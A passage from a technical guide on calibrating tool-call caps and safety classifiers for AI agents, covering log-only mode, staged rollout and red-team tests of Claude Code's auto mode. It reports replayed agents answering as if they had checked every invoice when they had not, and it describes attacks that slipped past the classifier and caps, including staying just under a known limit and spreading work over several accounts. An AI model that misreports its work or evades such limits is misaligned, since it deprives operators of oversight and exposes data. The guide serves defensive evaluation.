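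The researchers then enforced both caps live on the item-selection task. Quality is the value of the chosen items as a share of the best possible value:

| | Variables kept | Variables lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded blocks with more than 25 calls | 32% | 53% |
| Quality with a cap of 80 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Quality with a cap of 25 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Tokens per run with a cap of 80 | 37,000 | 162,000 |
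| Tokens per run with a cap of 25 | 113,000 | 498,000 |

The tighter cap tripled token use in both cases, so an operator who tightened it to save money would have spent more. Agents that kept their variables usually continued from where the cap had interrupted them. Agents that lost their variables restarted the inspection, and made 681 inspection calls per run to see about 26 different items. The replay correctly predicted that the cap would interrupt many blocks, but it did not predict that quality would fall slightly in one case and collapse in the other.

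Keeping the variables did not always help. When the researchers changed a navigation tool so that each call returned less, the tighter cap cut quality from 0.48 to 0.17 even with the variables kept. They had chosen that change by recalculating call counts in old traces, which they describe as "a design calculation, not evidence", since an agent given a different tool writes different code. The risk that an interrupted agent repeats its work also applies to a cap on a whole run, but the size of these effects probably won't carry over, because the experiments used small, specially trained models and at most 25 tasks per condition.

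Telling an agent about a limit can also change its behaviour before the limit is reached. When Zhao and colleagues announced their rule in the prompt, 181 of 400 runs aborted, more than they had predicted by replaying runs without the announcement. May and colleagues found no such effect in the first block of calls, where their agent attempted about 40 whether the prompt gave the cap as 25 or 80. Since agents differ, the operator has to test with the prompt that the live agent will receive.

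### Log-only mode

In log-only mode, the limit runs on live work and records what it would have stopped. Cloudflare recommends deploying a new rate rule with its Log action first and switching to blocking once the customer is confident in the rule. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* applies the same approach to rules on agents' tool calls and suggests collecting days or weeks of representative traffic. AWS's software separately counts how often a rule matches a request and how often the rule would have changed the decision. The second count better shows what enforcement would change because it leaves out calls that another rule already blocks.

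According to AWS, a sustained zero in that count means that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. This holds for the traffic observed, but a rule with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent could still produce no false alarms in 600 runs. AWS also reports when an evaluation was incomplete, and an operator should check for this before trusting a zero.

For a per-run cap, the operator should count the runs that exceed it rather than the calls over it. If the cap is 48 and a run makes 90 calls, 42 calls are over the cap, but enforcing it would stop only one run. AWS evaluates each log-only rule separately, so an operator who plans to enforce ten caps together also needs to count the runs that exceed at least one of them.

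Log-only mode tests the limit on current users, tools and tasks, which old traces may not cover. It also lets long runs continue, so a reviewer can see whether they finished useful work or were stuck in a loop. Because the limit doesn't stop any runs during this period, a much looser hard cap, such as the 200 calls suggested earlier, should stay in force.

### Staged rollout

Only enforcement shows how agents and users react to real stops. The operator can enforce the cap for a small share of principals and keep the rest in log-only mode for comparison. Assigning principals rather than individual runs to each group keeps a user from seeing the same task stop one day and finish the next.

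Small groups can reliably detect only large effects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in task completion from 90 to 85 percent, the operator needs about 680 runs in each group. Detecting a fall from 90 to 88 percent takes about 3,800 in each. The log-only group gives a more direct estimate of the cap's effect. If 50 of its 10,000 runs pass the cap and 40 of those finish successfully, ending runs at the cap would prevent successful completion in about 0.4 percent of all runs. This estimate assumes that enforcing the cap doesn't change how agents behave before they reach it. That may not hold if the prompt mentions the cap, so in that case the operator still needs the full comparison.

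A rollout also tests the counter. Cloudflare warns that its rate counters can lag by up to a few seconds, which may let excess requests through. An agent making four calls a second, like the one stuck on the accounting record, could make 12 more calls during a three-second delay.

The operator should decide in advance which results would end the rollout. AWS lets operators return an enforced rule to log-only mode without deleting it, so they can keep observing while they correct it.

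Anthropic released Claude Code's auto mode in stages, starting with internal use. It then made auto mode the default on most paid plans, but Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode later became the default for terminal and editor sessions on every plan.

### Miss rates and the cases behind them

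Normal runs provide no information about missed attacks, so the operator needs a separate set of harmful cases. Such cases are scarce, and the result depends heavily on how someone chose them, as three tests of auto mode show:

| Harmful cases | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's instructions | 17% | 9–30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |
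| Harmful actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 74–87% |

Anthropic ran the first two tests. The 17 percent figure represents nine misses, and halving the width of its interval would take roughly 200 real cases. The synthetic test has a much narrower interval, but it covers only the kinds of data leaks that Anthropic generated. Testing another 10,000 synthetic leaks would not show how often the classifier misses an agent that deletes the wrong files. The real cases also exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

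Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the third test, described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using requests that left the permitted scope or level of risk unclear. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Among the 160 it did check, it missed 70 percent of the harmful actions and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different workload. Their test also predates Anthropic's changes to the classifier. An operator who quotes a miss rate should therefore say what kind of cases it came from.

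### Attacks the developers have not seen

A developer who fixes a system using a set of test attacks may protect it against only those attacks. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, avoided this problem in a two-week trial of auto mode. Its staff inserted attacks and failures of varying severity into real coding sessions (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). They gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects.

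Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both shared and withheld attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement on the withheld attacks is stronger evidence, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic could study. Anthropic's article does not give the number of attacks, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for either rate.

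Withheld attacks still don't represent an attacker who studies the finished defence. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which planted text tried to hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against auto mode. If all attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4 percent. If repeats of a scenario always ended the same way, only 72 results would be independent and the bound would be about 4 percent.

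Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that within weeks the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past auto mode. The samples were small, and the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 23 to 88 percent. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, points out that this doesn't contradict the earlier result of zero successful attacks, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios tested. The rule of three covers only new attacks that resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

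Telling testers how a limit works matters even more for numerical caps, because avoiding a known cap takes only arithmetic. Testers should be told the cap, the counting rule, the time window and the conditions that reset the count, and they should get several attempts. The most useful result is the greatest harm they can do without triggering a limit. A high detection rate against testers who don't know the cap may only mean that they made more calls than they needed.

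### When to recalibrate

Some changes should prompt a new test even if the false-alarm rate still looks normal:

- **A new model.** Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the inputs and random seeds from 99 recorded runs, and it reproduced none of them. The original model reproduced all of them. The old traces therefore say little about how many calls the new model will make.
- **New or changed tools.** A search tool that returns fewer results per call makes the same task take more calls.
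- **A change to the harness.** In the experiments by May and colleagues, quality under a cap of 25 was 0.66 or 0.07 depending only on whether the agent's variables survived.
- **A new mix of tasks or users.** A cap that fits the old customers may stop a new group far more often.
- **A new version of a classifier or monitor.** Its refusals feed the escalation counters. Apollo Research also plans to repeat its tests when new models bring greater risks.

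The operator should also set an expiry date, because work can change gradually without any single event.

A hard cap censors new traces once it is in force, just as a limit does in a pilot. Continuing some of the stopped runs in a sandbox recovers the missing data but costs money, so Lotan and colleagues propose a fixed budget for it. Before continuing a run, the software reserves the largest number of extra steps that the run might need. If the remaining budget can't cover them, the software stops updating the bound, because counting unfinished runs as within the bound would make the cap look safer than it is.

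### One default from pilot to record

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has an agent that answers suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices. The company wants a tool-call cap that stops at most 1 percent of normal runs.

1. **Pilot and held-out runs.** The company records 1,200 runs and uses 800 of them to set the cap. By the conformal rank rule, it takes the 793rd count in ascending order, which is 40, and adds 20 percent to get 48. One of the 400 held-out runs exceeds 48. The upper bound is 4.7/400, or 1.2 percent, so the company hasn't yet shown that the cap meets its target.
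2. **Replay.** Four of the 1,200 runs exceed 48 calls, and all four finished correctly. Staff restore each one to its state before the 49th call and continue it five times with the cap refusing further calls. In 14 of the 20 continuations, the agent tells the supplier that it could not finish. In the other six, it answers as if it had checked every invoice. The company decides that the cap should pause the run for a person instead.
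3. **Log-only mode.** Over two weeks, 31 of 5,000 live runs pass 48 calls, while a hard cap of 200 stays in force. Three are loops. The other 28 are normal, a false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent with an interval of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. But 17 of them come from the 340 runs for a newly acquired subsidiary, where the rate is 5 percent. The company gives the subsidiary its own cap of 90, based on its own runs.
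4. **Attack tests.** In a sandbox, the cap pauses 29 of 40 attacks by testers who don't know the limits, but only one of 40 by testers who do. The most successful of these copies 2,350 supplier records with 47 calls. Lowering the cap to 40 would still allow 1,950, so the company instead limits each account to 200 distinct records a day. No account in the log-only data read more than 60. In 40 new attacks by testers who know both limits, no account gets past 200 records, but one tester uses five accounts to copy 1,000.
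5. **Staged rollout.** Enforcement starts with a tenth of accounts. The first 250 runs are too few to measure the false-alarm rate, but they expose a fault. The counter updates only after parallel calls return, so one run makes 55 calls before it pauses. After fixing this, the company enforces the caps for half of its accounts. They pause 8 of 2,500 runs, all of them normal. Task completion is 91 percent, compared with 92 percent in the other half, a difference that chance could easily explain.

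The company then enforces the caps for everyone and files this record with them:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | Pause after 48 tool calls per run, or 90 for the subsidiary; hard stop at 200 |
| Counting rule | Calls executed by the agent and its sub-agents, including failed calls |
| Pilot | 1,200 runs: 800 to set the cap and 400 to test it |
| Task mix | 70% payment dates, 25% disputed amounts, 5% full account checks |
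| Dates | Pilot in March, full enforcement on 1 June, expiry on 1 December |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 8 of 2,500 runs, or 0.3% (95% interval 0.2–0.6%) |
| Attacks tested | 120, including 80 by testers who knew the limits |
| Known gap | Several accounts working together can exceed the daily record limit |
| Owner | Head of supplier systems |
| Recalibrate after | A new model, tool, harness, task type or customer group |

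In September, the company switches to a new model. The owner returns the caps of 48 and 90 to log-only mode and keeps the hard stop at 200. Of the first 300 runs, 15 exceed their cap without any fault, because the new model looks up invoices one at a time, whereas the old one requested them in batches. The false-alarm rate is now about 5 percent, so the company starts a new pilot.
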